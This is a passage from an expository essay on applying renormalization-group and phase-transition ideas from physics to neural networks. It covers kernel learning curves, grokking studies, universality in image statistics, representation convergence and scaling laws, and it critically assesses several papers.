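where c is the sum of the eigenvalues removed so far. A single adjusted number takes the place of all the discarded modes, as in the effective theories of physics.

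With λ_k = k⁻², the eigenvalues above mode k add up to about 1/k. For 10,000 examples and κ = 1, the threshold is mode 100, and removing the modes above it raises κ by 1%. For 100 examples and κ = 0.01, the ratio κ/P is the same, so the simple filter puts the threshold at mode 100 again. But removing the modes above it now doubles the noise κ, which makes more modes unlearnable. The condition λ_k = (κ + 1/k)/P gives a corrected threshold of about 62.

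With κ = 0, the removed modes supply all the noise, and the number of learnable modes is proportional to the number of examples, P. Suppose the eigenvalues and the squared target coefficients both fall as k^−(1+α). The squared error then falls as P^(−α), compared with P^(−α/(1+α)) when κ is fixed above zero. For α = 1, ten times as much data reduces the error by a factor of 10 when κ = 0 and about 3 when κ is fixed above zero. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues call this derivation heuristic because its approximations are only borderline valid at κ = 0, but the exponent matches one that other researchers had already derived without the RG.

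The renormalization flow can remove modes only until it reaches the first learnable one, so the amount and type of data determine where it ends. In a magnet, coarse-graining can continue until a single block fills the sample.

Patterns in real data are rarely independent. If x follows a bell curve, the pattern x² − 1 is uncorrelated with x but completely determined by it. Removing such a pattern adds more noise for some inputs than for others. Howard, Jefferson and colleagues tested this on a model that can represent only these two patterns, with the target x⁵ − 10x³ + 15x, which is uncorrelated with both. Standard theory predicts an average output of zero, while the RG calculation predicts a slight downward slope, of at most 0.03 for their main settings. Simulations with 100 examples showed the trend predicted by the RG calculation, though the effect is tiny compared with the target, whose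 typical size is about 11.

Their method removes detail without rescaling what is left. It therefore can't classify changes as relevant or irrelevant.

### Adding the rescaling step

*Renormalization group for deep neural networks* supplies this step. It assumes that both the eigenvalues and the target follow power laws,

λ_k ∝ k^−(1+α) and y_k² ∝ k^−(1+β),

where α and β describe the kernel, the data and the task and have nothing to do with the critical exponents of magnets. The network half-learns the mode at which λ_k = κ/P, so the threshold is

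k_P = (P/κ)^(1/(1+α)).

For P/κ = 10,000, this is mode 100 if α = 1 and about mode 2,150 if α = 0.2, because the eigenvalues fall more slowly when α is smaller.

Suppose there are 1,000 modes, α = 1 and the threshold is mode 100. An RG step could remove modes 501 to 1,000 and then double the label of every remaining mode, so the labels again run up to 1,000 and the threshold moves to 200. Since doubling k changes a power law only by a constant factor, the result looks like the original system with P/κ four times as large. In general, stretching the labels by a factor ℓ multiplies P/κ by ℓ^(1+α). P/κ is therefore a relevant coupling, like a magnet's distance from its critical temperature. The modes far above the threshold correspond to a magnet at its critical point because their fluctuations follow a power law, which has no characteristic scale. If the eigenvalues fell exponentially, relabelling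 would change the form of the description and there would be no flow.

The same reasoning gives the learning curve. Most of the systematic error comes from modes above the threshold, and summing y_k² over them gives an error proportional to k_P^(−β), or

(P/κ)^(−β/(1+α)).

Random variation between trained networks adds a term to the error that falls as (P/κ)^(−α/(1+α)). For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, ten times as much data reduces the systematic error by a factor of 1.8 and the random part by 1.5. Large language models also have power-law learning curves, but this derivation assumes power laws in the data and the kernel. It explains how their exponents lead to the loss exponent, but not why the data have such exponents.

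### Interactions without locality

So far every mode evolves separately under the RG. To make them interact, the paper adds a term proportional to the fourth power of the error at each input. This could be part of the loss function, or stand for finite width, a finite learning rate or another departure from the ideal case. If the eigenmodes overlap like random vectors, the term becomes approximately

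PU × [Σ_k (f_k − y_k)²]²,

where U is the strength of the interaction. An error in one mode now changes the penalty for errors in all the others. A magnet's energy contains a similar fourth-power term, but three properties that keep the calculation simple there are absent here.

One is locality. The magnet's interaction multiplies the field by itself at a single point, but squaring the sum above multiplies together the network's errors on unrelated inputs, such as a photograph of a cat and one of a lorry.

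The same laws also hold at every point in a magnet. This translation invariance imposes a conservation rule on the magnet's waves, so only certain combinations can interact, and the rule still holds after rescaling. The eigenmodes have no such rule. They interact in pairs, where the two modes in each pair share a label, and pairs with any two labels can interact.

The spectrum isn't continuous either, because the modes are labeled by whole numbers. Doubling the labels leaves gaps at every odd number. To fill them, the paper constructs a continuous version of the modes, in which a band of nearby labels represents each original mode. Rescaling by ℓ makes the band ℓ times wider. This increases the contribution of the average errors by a factor of ℓ, because they vary smoothly with k, but doesn't increase the contribution of the random errors, because they are independent at different k.

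As a result, one interaction can grow at several rates. In a magnet, each perturbation has a single exponent y, but here the exponent can lie anywhere in a *scaling interval* from 2β − 1 to 2β, depending on whether average or random errors are involved. The interaction is strictly relevant if the whole interval is above zero and strictly irrelevant if it is all below zero. For β = 1.2, the interval runs from 1.4 to 2.4, so the interaction is strictly relevant. For β = 0.3, which the paper uses in its simulations, the interval runs from −0.4 to 0.6. Because this interval contains zero, the interaction fits neither category, and one has to solve the flow equations.

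Those equations depend explicitly on how much detail has already been removed. In a three-dimensional magnet, rescaling strengthens the interaction and removing modes weakens it. These effects balance at the fixed point that gives the measured exponents. In the network, this balance shifts at every step, so no such fixed point exists.

### The Gaussian fixed point at large P

The remaining fixed point is the Gaussian process, which has no interaction. The network approaches it as the number of examples P grows, even though the interaction is relevant, because the flow starts at the highest modes and stops at k_P. More examples raise k_P, which shortens the flow, so the interaction grows less. Two networks with different values of U therefore become more alike as P increases, and their learning curves approach the same power law. Particle physicists call this behavior asymptotic freedom. It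 requires β > 0. For targets with more weight in the high modes, the fixed point is unstable.

This universality is weaker than the one in magnets, because the network ends up with exactly the exponents of the theory without interactions, while the magnet's interacting fixed point has exponents that no such theory predicts correctly. The network can also approach these exponents extremely slowly. For α = 0.2 and β = 0.3, the corrections shrink relative to the leading terms as P^(−0.25) or P^(−0.17). Making them ten times smaller takes 10,000 times as much data in the first case and a million times as much in the second. The paper warns that the deviations may be significant for any realistic amount of data.

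### Simulations and the transfer of settings

The paper compares its predictions with simulations that ran for about 50 million steps each. The RG matched the simulated average error in each mode, and its variance, better than the plain Gaussian process or a calculation that treats U as a small correction. The remaining differences were largest near the learning threshold, where fluctuations matter most.

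However, the simulated model was linear, multiplying each input by a single set of weights. The data were artificial, made to have power-law spectra, and the interaction came from a fourth-power term that the researchers added to the loss. They used real data, the CIFAR-10 photographs, only to check that the eigenvalues roughly follow a power law and that the eigenmodes overlap like random vectors. The agreement is good evidence that the RG equations approximate this model well, but they have not been tested on a non-linear network of finite width.

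Companies tune settings such as the learning rate on small models and want to know how to change them for large ones. The simulations also illustrate how RG might help. Two systems with different numbers of modes should behave alike on the modes they share if one lies on the RG flow of the other. The paper takes a system with 1,000 examples and κ = 3.98. With 500 examples and the same settings, the errors were larger, but with κ and U recalculated from the flow, they matched the larger system's errors mode by mode.

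Without the interaction, halving κ along with P is enough, since the filter depends only on κ/P. The RG gives the extra adjustment that the interaction requires. Half the data can do as well only because the noise is strong enough to be the main limit on learning. The paper calls the demonstration artificial and leaves a change of width, the case that matters in practice, to future work.

### Correcting for finite width

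For an untrained network, the correction is simply an excess kurtosis of 6/N, so a few hundred neurons already come close to the infinite-width limit. After training, the accuracy of the approximation also depends on the number of training examples. Helias, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Lecture notes*, explain that the Gaussian process describes wide networks trained on a limited number of examples. If width and the number of examples grow in proportion, the theory has to be modified even in the limit where both are infinite.

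The finite-width calculation in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* points the same way. For one hidden layer of linear neurons, it produces an interaction of the form used above. Comparing the coefficients gives

U = −g²P/(4Nκ²),

where g sets the size of the output weights. The strength depends on P/N, so at fixed width it increases with the amount of data. The argument for the Gaussian fixed point instead keeps U the same while P grows, so it doesn't show that a network of fixed width approaches a Gaussian process. U is also negative here, while the simulations used a positive value, and a negative U makes the formula usable only as an expansion for small errors. Howard, Chowdhury and colleagues propose classifying all finite-width corrections as relevant, irrelevant or marginal (neither growing nor shrinking). This derivation shows that such a classification also has to specify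 how P changes with N.

The fixed kernel leaves out *feature learning*, the adaptation of a network's internal representations to its task. Suppose one network learns to name the animals in a set of photographs, and another learns to name the places where the photographs were taken. In the Gaussian-process limit, the kernel doesn't depend on the target, so both networks have the same kernel and the same order of modes. Real networks can form different representations for the two tasks, and Helias and colleagues regard this as central to why real networks perform better and need fewer examples.

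Theorists can treat weak feature learning as a correction to the Gaussian process, expanding in the strength of the non-linearity or in the deviations from a Gaussian distribution. When the width is comparable to the amount of training data, they solve for a kernel that depends on the target. In deep linear networks, learning only rescales this kernel, but in non-linear ones it may also change the kernel's shape. Infinite width is therefore a good starting point if a network is wide relative to its data and its kernel stays nearly fixed. Under strong feature learning, the order of the modes can change, and an RG that removes them in their original order may discard a pattern the trained network has learned.

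The approximations in *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* further limit where it applies. It ignores differences between random datasets, which makes the training error equal to the error on new data, so it cannot describe overfitting. It also drops a six-way interaction that the RG steps create.

Even a complete theory of this kind would describe outputs averaged over many networks. Someone studying one trained language model may want to know which activations retrieve a fact or track who is speaking, but the theory averages over the weights that determine this. Greenspan and colleagues note that language models track topics and speakers over long stretches of text and grammar over short ones, and that this hierarchy need not match the order of the kernel's eigenmodes. A mode that the theory can discard when predicting the average loss might still determine the answer to a particular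 question.

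## Grokking as a phase transition, with neurons grouped into blocks

Feature learning, which the fixed-kernel theory leaves out, sometimes happens abruptly. Suppose a network learns addition modulo 97, where sums wrap around at 97 as hours do at 12, by training on half of the 97² (9,409) possible pairs of numbers. It may soon answer every training pair correctly but still do little better than chance on the others, which means it has only memorized its examples. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs jumps to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues reported this delayed generalization in 2022 and named it *grokking*.

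Researchers often call grokking a phase transition. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that the name requires more than a steep curve. There has to be an order parameter, a quantity that is small in one phase and large in the other, and preferably not test accuracy, since that is what one wants to explain. Its fluctuations should grow near the transition, and the change should become sharper as the system grows, as a magnetization curve steepens with the number of spins. To test for this sharpening in a network, one first has to decide what counts as its size.

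### Specialized neurons as droplets

*Grokking as a First Order Phase Transition in Two Layer Networks* (Rubin, Seroussi and Ringel, 2023) compares grokking to the condensation of vapour. Its order parameter Φ measures how closely a hidden neuron's weights align with a feature of the target. The probability of a value of Φ is proportional to e^(−dS(Φ)), where d is the number of inputs and the function S does not grow with d. At first S is lowest at Φ = 0, so the neurons ignore the feature. With more data or less noise, a second low point, away from zero, becomes equally deep. If d is 1,000, a difference in depth of 0.01 makes the deeper point 22,000 times as likely as the other, so a small change in conditions can produce a jump, which physicists call a first-order transition.

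Some neurons switch before others. The first to pick up the feature reduce the network's error, which weakens the push on the rest to switch. Similarly, in a compressed vapour, the first droplets relieve the pressure, so liquid and vapour coexist for a while. Rubin and colleagues call the first neurons droplets, but the theory has no distance between neurons, so they do not form a cluster.

In experiments with 200 networks, the change became sharper as Rubin and colleagues increased the width, the number of inputs and the amount of data together. The smallest networks began to learn a cubic part of the target from 3,000 examples, whereas infinite-width theory predicts they would need about 500,000. This is good evidence for abrupt feature learning but is less informative about the delay, because the theory describes networks trained to equilibrium and the transition occurs as the noise, width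 or amount of data varies, not over time. The theory's main approximation also removes the difference between training and test error.

### Whether the jump sharpens with size

In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used the modulus p as the system size and kept the same transformer throughout, since widening the network would change the model. Their order parameter m is the logarithm of the variance of the hidden activations on unseen pairs in the five strongest directions, divided by the variance in all the others. If those five directions carry 90% of the total variance, m is 2.2. They trained 50 networks for each combination of 13 primes and 10 training fractions, then added a finer set of fractions for six primes up to 397.

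As p increased, m rose more steeply with the fraction of pairs used for training. Bi and colleagues also calculated

U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩/(3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets mean an average over runs. In a magnet, curves of this kind for different sizes cross at the critical point, because the fluctuations there look alike at every size. Here they crossed at a training fraction of about 0.39 in the first set of runs and 0.42 in the second.

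The peak variance between runs also kept growing with p, whereas in a smooth crossover it would level off. A power law fit this growth better than a levelling curve, 1 − e^(−bp), by 16.8 on the Akaike information criterion, a score for comparing fits on which a lead of 10 is usually considered strong. But this levelling curve can never rise faster than in proportion to p, so it would also fit worse than a power law if the data came from a crossover that grew quickly over this range and flattened later. Bi and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a simple alternative, and they leave the order of the transition open. At the largest primes U becomes negative, which suggests a first-order jump, but the runs do not split into two groups, as they would if two phases coexisted. Bi and colleagues measured networks late in training, so their result concerns how much data a network needs to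 generalize, not how long it takes.

Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, measures a network's size by its number of parameters, N. Wang feeds the network's gradients into a model of earthquakes, where large values spill over to their neighbours on a random graph, and finds that the largest avalanche grows as N^D. Independent random gradients give a D of about 1. While networks learned the logical function XOR, D rose from 0.90 to 1.20. The networks saw all four possible XOR inputs in training, so this was not delayed generalization. A second study, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (2026), covers modular addition, where D fell from 1.12 to 0.92. Wang suggests that both tasks are attracted to a shared critical state at D = 1. However, D crossed 1 in both tasks, and an attractor should have held it there.

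*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* (2026) compares models of 0.8, 19 and 85 million parameters, but it uses only three weight decay settings, which it says are too few to fully test scaling with model size.

### From 500 neurons to 250 blocks

None of these studies coarse-grains the network itself. In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to do so with an RG step that merges neurons. They trained 30 networks with one hidden layer of 500 neurons on addition modulo 97. Each network had its own initial weights and trained on a different random half of the pairs. All 30 reached 99% test accuracy between epochs 170 and 182 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), and the average accuracy rose fastest at epoch 145.

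The order parameter is S, the sum of the squares of all the weights, and each neuron's contribution, s_i, is treated as a spin. Weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, acts as a magnetic field because it adds a term proportional to S to the loss. The epoch corresponds to inverse temperature and variation between runs corresponds to thermal fluctuations, though Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the runs are not samples from thermal equilibrium.

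The coupling between two neurons is the second derivative of the loss L,

J_ij = ∂²L/∂s_i∂s_j,

which for this network has an exact formula. It is large when two neurons respond to the same inputs and have similar output weights.

Blocks require neighbours, but hidden neurons have no positions. One can swap two of them, along with their weights, without changing anything the network does. Chen and colleagues therefore give each neuron a coordinate v_i, choosing the coordinates that minimize

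Σ |J_ij| (v_i − v_j)²,

where the sum runs over all pairs. The coordinates must add up to zero and their squares to 1, which rules out putting every neuron in the same place. The solution is the Fiedler vector, an eigenvector of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. Suppose neurons A and B have a coupling of 1 with each other and of 2 with C. The best coordinates are 0.71 for A, 0 for C and −0.71 for B, so C goes in the middle. *Laplacian Renormalization Group for heterogeneous networks* (2022) had already used the graph Laplacian to define blocks in networks without a geometry.

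Chen and colleagues keep only the order of the coordinates, which puts the 500 neurons in a line, and merge adjacent pairs into 250 blocks. A block's spin is the average of its two neurons' s_i, and the coupling between two blocks is the sum of the four couplings between their neurons. Two numbers summarize each line: K₁, the average strength of the coupling between adjacent sites, and K₂, the average between sites two places apart. Chen and colleagues calculated both, before and after merging, for 65 configurations that covered 13 epochs and five settings of weight decay. They then fitted a linear rule for how changes before merging (Δ) translate into changes after it (Δ′):

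Δ′K₁ = −0.45 ΔK₁ + 2.72 ΔK₂

Δ′K₂ = 0.87 ΔK₁ + 0.40 ΔK₂.

The eigenvalues of this 2 × 2 map are 1.57 and −1.62. Chen and colleagues assign 1.57 to weight decay, because changing the weight decay moves K₁ and K₂ mostly along its eigenvector. They assign −1.62 to the epoch. Merging doubles the spacing, so y_h = log₂ 1.57 = 0.65. A negative number has no real logarithm, so they find y_t by applying the fitted map twice. This multiplies a deviation by 2.61 and quadruples the spacing, so y_t = log₄ 2.61 = 0.69, the same value as if they had ignored the minus sign. They then use standard formulas for a one-dimensional system to calculate five critical exponents from y_h and y_t, and compare these with direct estimates from the training runs.

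| Exponent | Source of the direct estimate | Direct | From the map | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α | Variance of the loss between runs, epochs 107–133 | 0.549 | 0.556 | 1.2% |
| β | Change in the average S, epochs 180–256 | 0.545 | 0.503 | 8.3% |
| γ | Variance of S between runs, epochs 153–171 | 0.480 | 0.438 | 9.7% |
| ν | Spread of grokking times at seven moduli | 1.400 | 1.444 | 3.1% |
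| δ | S at epoch 145 with different weight decay | 2.001 | 1.870 | 7.0% |

### How much the agreement proves

All five values from the map depend on y_t and y_h, so their agreements with the direct estimates are not independent. These two exponents are also nearly equal, because the diagonal entries of the map almost cancel. Setting both to 0.67 gives 0.51, 0.49, 0.51, 1.49 and 2.03, all within 12% of the direct estimates, so one fitted number effectively accounts for most of the agreement in the table.

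That number is based on little data, because the fit gives most weight to configurations near epoch 145 and a weight decay of 15. The central configuration and its four nearest neighbours have 97% of the total weight, and each line of the rule has three numbers to fit, including a constant. The direct estimates are also fragile. The estimates of α, β and γ each use only one side of the transition and cover about a factor of three in distance from it. The window for β extends to 77% beyond epoch 145, whereas xenon follows its predicted curve only within about 2% of the critical temperature. The variance of S peaks at epoch 118, although γ is supposed to describe a divergence at epoch 145.

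Coupling between neurons depends only weakly on their distance along the line. Average coupling falls steadily with distance, but it is only 2.1 times as strong in the nearest fortieth of the line's length as in the farthest fortieth. A neuron in the middle has 24 others within that nearest range, and they supply at most about 10% of its total coupling. In the standard Ising chain, two neighbours supply all of it. The method also produces some of the decline itself, because it places strongly coupled neurons close together. Chen and colleagues compared their ordering with a random one, which showed no decline. A stricter control would shuffle the couplings among the pairs and then apply the same method.

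Weak locality creates a problem for the analogy. An Ising chain with short-range interactions has no phase transition above zero temperature, so a critical point on a line of neurons would seem to need long-range interactions. But Chen and colleagues note that their exponents rely partly on a relation that assumes short-range interactions.

They attribute the second eigenvalue's minus sign to reducing the whole coupling matrix to two numbers, rather than to a real alternation. That is plausible, but an approximation that gets the sign wrong may also get the size wrong. Applying the fitted map twice doesn't test this, because they never merged the blocks a second time.

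The eigenvalues also depend on a choice of units. Defining a block's spin as the total of its neurons' s_i, instead of their average, seems at least as natural and would keep S the same after merging. Every block coupling would then be a quarter as large. The eigenvalues would become 0.39 and −0.40, both changes would be irrelevant in the RG sense, and ν would be negative. An ordinary RG calculation settles such choices by requiring a fixed point.

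Chen and colleagues do not show that the couplings at epoch 145 are a fixed point, and the slope of a map gives a critical exponent only at a fixed point. For example, the Maris–Kadanoff rule has a slope of 1.25 at K = 0.3, far from its fixed point. The same formula would convert this slope into ν = 1.55, but that number does not describe any property of the magnet.

The comparison for ν is also difficult because it uses two notions of size. The map doubles the spacing between neurons, while the direct estimate measures how the spread in grokking times shrinks as the modulus p grows. In a magnet, block size and sample size are both lengths, but merging neurons does not change p. Chen and colleagues state the link between the two notions as a hypothesis. The spread fell roughly as p^(−0.71), but ordinary averaging could also produce a decline of this kind, giving p^(−0.5) for p independent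 contributions and p^(−1) for p² of them.

The weight norm is not a convincing order parameter either. In *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale*, Truong, Doan and colleagues (2026) found that similar networks grok at nearly the same norm when left to train freely. They then fixed the norm at values from 15% below to 15% above that level. The networks still grokked, and each increase of 10 percentage points roughly doubled the time they took. A network can therefore go from memorizing to generalizing while its norm stays constant, so the norm affects when grokking happens but does not distinguish the two phases.

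### What replication would have to show

The most direct test is to keep merging blocks and check whether the same map describes every step and whether networks at the transition approach a fixed point. Five steps would reduce 500 neurons to 15 blocks.

Neuroscientists have also grouped real neurons, whose long connections likewise make physical distance a poor guide to which ones belong together. Meshulam, Gauthier and colleagues (2018), in *Coarse-graining, fixed points, and scaling in a large population of neurons*, recorded 1,485 cells in a mouse's hippocampus and repeatedly merged the most correlated pairs, up to clusters of 256. The distribution of activity approached a fixed form that was not a bell curve, and the scaling exponents agreed across three mice. Such scaling does not establish that the network is near a critical point. *Latent dynamical variables produce signatures of spatiotemporal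 criticality in large biological systems* (2020) reproduces it with simulated cells that respond to several shared hidden signals. *Phenomenological renormalization group in neuronal models near criticality* (2025) finds that signs of scaling are strongest at its models' critical points, but that false signs appear when the data are divided into unsuitable time intervals.

Repeating the analysis at other widths would test whether the distance between neurons is meaningful. If coupling falls off over the same number of neurons whether the network has 500 or 5,000, the line has a real local scale. If it falls off over a fixed fraction of the line, each neuron interacts appreciably with a constant share of the network, and the short-range formulas do not apply. The eigenvalues should also converge as the width grows.

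Showing universality would require finding the same exponents in other tasks and architectures, and explaining in advance which tasks and architectures should have different ones. Bi and colleagues found signs of a transition for subtraction and multiplication as well as addition, but their estimates of the exponents were too unstable to compare. A useful control would be to apply the same procedure to networks that memorize and never generalize. If those networks had similar exponents, the exponents would not be describing grokking.

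## Regularities shared across datasets and networks

Chen and colleagues measured the grokking exponents on one task and one architecture. Batterman's argument starts from behavior that many different systems share, so anyone applying it to neural networks first has to find such behavior. Batterman looks for it in the data.

Batterman and Woodward (2025), in *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions*, ask why image classifiers with far more weights than training examples still do well on new pictures. Classical statistical learning theory gives no useful limit on their errors, because it allows the data to follow any probability distribution, including those that make learning very hard. Batterman and Woodward answer that real images follow very special distributions. In a shorter version of the paper, they say that one can understand why networks succeed "without having to provide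 a detailed account of their inner workings". In the longer version, they separate this question from explainability, since knowing why networks in general recognize dogs does not explain why a particular network called a particular cat a dog.

### Scale invariance in photographs

Their first evidence is from the 1990s, when Daniel Ruderman and William Bialek photographed trees, rocks and a stream in a New Jersey park. They measured how much of the variation in brightness (on a logarithmic scale) occurs at each spatial frequency k, where high frequencies correspond to fine detail. It followed

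S(k) = A/k^(2−η), with η = 0.19,

so doubling the frequency divides the variation by about 3.5. They also averaged the pixels in blocks of up to 32 × 32, much as Kadanoff did with spins. After they rescaled the contrast, its distribution had the same shape at every block size. Ruderman then turned every pixel either black or white, which changed η only from 0.19 to 0.20.

Ruderman explained the power law with a simple model. Imagine dropping cardboard shapes on the floor, each painted a random shade of grey, until they cover it. Let p₂ be the probability that a dropped shape covers both of two points a distance x apart, and p₁ the probability that it covers exactly one. The last shape to cover either point decides whether they end up on the same visible shape, which happens with probability

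P_same(x) = p₂/(p₁ + p₂).

If shapes cover exactly one of the two points three times as often as they cover both, P_same is ¼. Different shapes have unrelated shades, so the correlation in brightness is C₀ × P_same(x), where C₀ is a constant. The choice of shades affects C₀ but not how the correlation falls with distance.

This is the kind of demonstration Batterman asks for, showing that a detail does not matter. The power law would be the same with only two shades, which helps explain the black-and-white result. But the model doesn't explain why so many different scenes have the distribution of apparent object sizes that the power law requires.

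In *The Underlying Scaling Laws and Universal Statistical Structure of Complex Datasets*, Levi and Oz (2023) looked for similar regularities in the image datasets used to train networks. They calculated the covariance of every pair of pixels and the eigenvalues of the resulting matrix. After about ten large eigenvalues, most of the rest fell as i^(−1−α), where i is an eigenvalue's rank and α was at most ½ for every real dataset. The theory of learning curves for wide networks assumes power laws like this.

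Batterman and Woodward describe the datasets as a universality class and match α to Ruderman's η, but the two exponents measure different things. In a two-dimensional image, the number of waves with frequencies below k grows as k², so Ruderman and Bialek's spectrum corresponds to eigenvalues that fall as i^(−0.905), which is an α of about −0.1. A positive α means the eigenvalues fall faster than this.

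A larger problem is that both exponents describe only pairs of pixels. Batterman and Woodward take the difference between real images and uncorrelated Gaussian data as a sign of higher-order structure. However, Levi and Oz also generated *correlated* Gaussian data, which has the same power law but no higher-order structure, so pairwise correlations alone could explain the difference. Ruderman and Bialek's contrast distribution is better evidence for higher-order structure, because extreme values are more common in it than in a bell curve.

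### From correlations in the data to correlations in use

Higher-order structure matters because pairwise statistics may not be enough to tell two classes apart. Suppose an image has three pixels, each +1 or −1. Their product is always +1 in class A and −1 in class B, and all the combinations allowed in a class are equally likely. Every pixel and every pair of pixels then has the same statistics in both classes, and only the statistics of all three pixels together differ. Batterman and Woodward think that telling cats from dogs similarly requires correlations among three or more pixels. They compare a classifier to a materials scientist who has to know both the proportions and the arrangement of a composite's parts to predict how it conducts heat.

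They tested this with the mathematician Stephan Wojtowytsch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. For each digit, they calculated how often two white pixels occur at a given displacement from each other, and how often a third white pixel also occurs at a fixed displacement from the first. The plots for triples differ more clearly between digits, such as sevens and fours, than the plots for pairs do.

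This comparison of plots is weak evidence that classification needs triples. Assigning each MNIST digit to the class with the nearest average image gets about 82% right using only the averages of individual pixels. Batterman and Woodward's plots average over positions in the image, so they discard where the ink is. Triples do contain enough information to classify any image that can be classified regardless of position, because John Yellott and Geoffrey Iverson proved in 1992 that the full set of three-point correlations determines a finite image, apart from its position. But the pixels contain that information too, so the proof doesn't show what a network extracts from them.

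Batterman and Woodward cite Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney's study of trained weights as evidence that networks use the correlations. If the entries of a weight matrix W are independent random numbers, the eigenvalues of WᵀW stay within a narrow range, such as 0.25 to 2.25 for a large, suitably scaled matrix with four times as many rows as columns. Training large networks on real images produces a long tail of much larger eigenvalues, which Martin and Mahoney interpret as the weights learning the correlations in the data.

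Batterman and Woodward add that the weights and the data have the same exponent. Eigenvalues that fall with rank as i^(−1.5) have a density that falls as λ^(−1.67), whereas Martin and Mahoney mostly fitted densities with exponents between 2 and 4, so the comparison needs care. Martin and Mahoney also produced the whole range of spectra, from nearly random to heavy-tailed, in one small network by changing only the batch size, the number of examples in each training step. The data stayed the same, so the tail cannot simply be a copy of the data's spectrum.

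Following what a network learns over time gives more direct evidence. In *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, Refinetti and colleagues (2022) conjecture that classifiers first use simple statistics of their inputs and later add higher-order ones. They first trained a single neuron to separate points in two rectangles with a straight line. The line initially depended on the average position of each class, then also on the spread within each class, and finally on fourth-order statistics, which brought it close to the best possible line. The third-order contribution was zero because the rectangles are symmetric. They then trained larger networks on artificial versions of the CIFAR-10 photographs that matched the real ones in only some statistics. The results fit the conjecture, although Batterman and Woodward call them somewhat preliminary.

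*Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that Jason Jo and Yoshua Bengio made networks do far worse on test images just by filtering some spatial frequencies out of the training images. Networks therefore depend on some of these surface statistics.

Networks may also ignore useful regularities. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) proves this for a network with one hidden layer and artificial data with two informative coordinates. The first is +1 for one class and −1 for the other. The second is 0 for one class and either +1 or −1 for the other, so its variance identifies the class but its average does not. The trained network relies almost entirely on the first coordinate. Its weights for the second barely change from their starting values, although using both would separate the classes by a wider margin.

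Batterman and Woodward point out that a network can memorize images with random labels but then does no better than chance on new images. Shuffling the labels doesn't change the correlations between pixels, so these correlations cannot explain generalization by themselves. They must also be related to the labels, and the network must find that relation.

Batterman and Woodward argue mostly from image classification. They expect their argument to extend further, and mention that networks do less well on tables of data, where neighboring entries need not have similar values. This weaker performance supports their view that data matter, but it also means that success depends on a match between the data and the network. An explanation can leave out the individual weights but may still need to mention the architecture and the training method.

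### What different networks have in common

If the structure of the data largely determines what networks learn, different networks should resemble each other. Wes Gurnee and colleagues tested this in 2024 using small language models that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights. They measured how strongly each neuron's activations correlated with those of neurons in the other models over 100 million tokens. Between 1% and 5% of neurons had a close counterpart. Many of these had a recognizable role, such as responding to a particular letter or position in the text.

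At least 95% of the neurons had no close counterpart, although the models had the same task and training data. This suggests multiple realizability at the level of neurons, which supports leaving individual neurons out of a general account of such models. But matching neurons one to one misses any feature that one model stores in a single neuron and another spreads over several.

When researchers compare networks by their features instead of their neurons, they can fail to find shared features because of the method they use to look for them. In 2025, Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained several sparse autoencoders, which break down a network's activations into a large set of features, on the same layer of the same language model. In one case, only about 30% of the features recurred when they changed the autoencoder's random seed.

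Networks with different weights may still learn in a similar order. Jialin Mao and colleagues tracked image classifiers with many architectures, sizes and training methods as they learned CIFAR-10. They described each network by the probabilities it assigned to the ten possible labels of every image. This description takes 450,000 independent numbers for the 50,000 training images, but the paths that the networks' predictions followed during training all lay close to the same surface of only a few dimensions. Larger networks moved along it faster, and architecture affected the path more than the training method did.

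Even a random walk in a very high-dimensional space can look low-dimensional, with about 61% of the variance along its path in one direction and 83% in three. But separate random walks would each have their own directions, so this cannot explain why different networks share the same surface. A better explanation may be that most of the networks start from near-equal probabilities and end close to the correct labels. Mao and colleagues also started some networks from very different predictions, and these joined a similar path too. The result is strong evidence of shared behavior on one dataset, but it does not show which features of the networks could change without affecting the path.

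In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, a broader claim that as models improve, their internal representations converge because all of them model the same world. To compare a vision model with a language model, they took about 1,000 captioned pictures. For each one, they found the ten most similar pictures according to the vision model and the ten most similar captions according to the language model, then counted how many of those pictures had their captions in the second list. The overlap with vision models was greater for better language models, but the highest score was only about 0.16, or an average of 1.6 matches out of ten, compared with 0.01 expected by chance.

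Later tests have had mixed results. In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated the representations of one text model into those of another without any examples of the same text in both. This would be very hard if the two models arranged texts in unrelated ways. But in 2026, Fabian Gröger and colleagues showed that some standard measures of similarity rise automatically as networks get larger.

It is easy to see how this can happen with a common measure called linear centered kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two networks rate the similarity of every pair of inputs. For two sets of independent random activations, with d neurons each and n inputs, the usual estimate of CKA is about

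d/(d + n).

With 1,000 inputs, two unrelated sets of random activations score about 0.09 if d is 100, 0.5 if d is 1,000 and 0.8 if d is 4,000. When Gröger and colleagues corrected for such effects, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared, but models still agreed on which inputs were close neighbors. The best-supported version of the hypothesis is therefore limited to this local agreement, which is weaker than Huh and colleagues' original claim.

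### Scaling laws

The strongest candidate for universality in neural networks is the way their error falls with scale. In 2017 Joel Hestness and colleagues found that error fell roughly as a power of the amount of training data in translation, language modeling, image classification and speech recognition. Better architectures lowered the error but didn't seem to change the exponent, much as Kadanoff's perturbation changes the constants of a magnetization curve but not its shape. The exponent did differ between tasks. It was about 0.07 for language modeling, where ten times as much data reduces the error by about 15%, and about 0.3 for image classification, where the same increase reduces it by about 50%.

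In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured how the loss of transformer language models depends on three quantities. Each result in the table applies when the other quantities do not limit the model's performance.

| Quantity increased | Exponent | Fall in loss for a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 16% |
| Training data | 0.095 | 20% |
| Computation | 0.050 | 11% |

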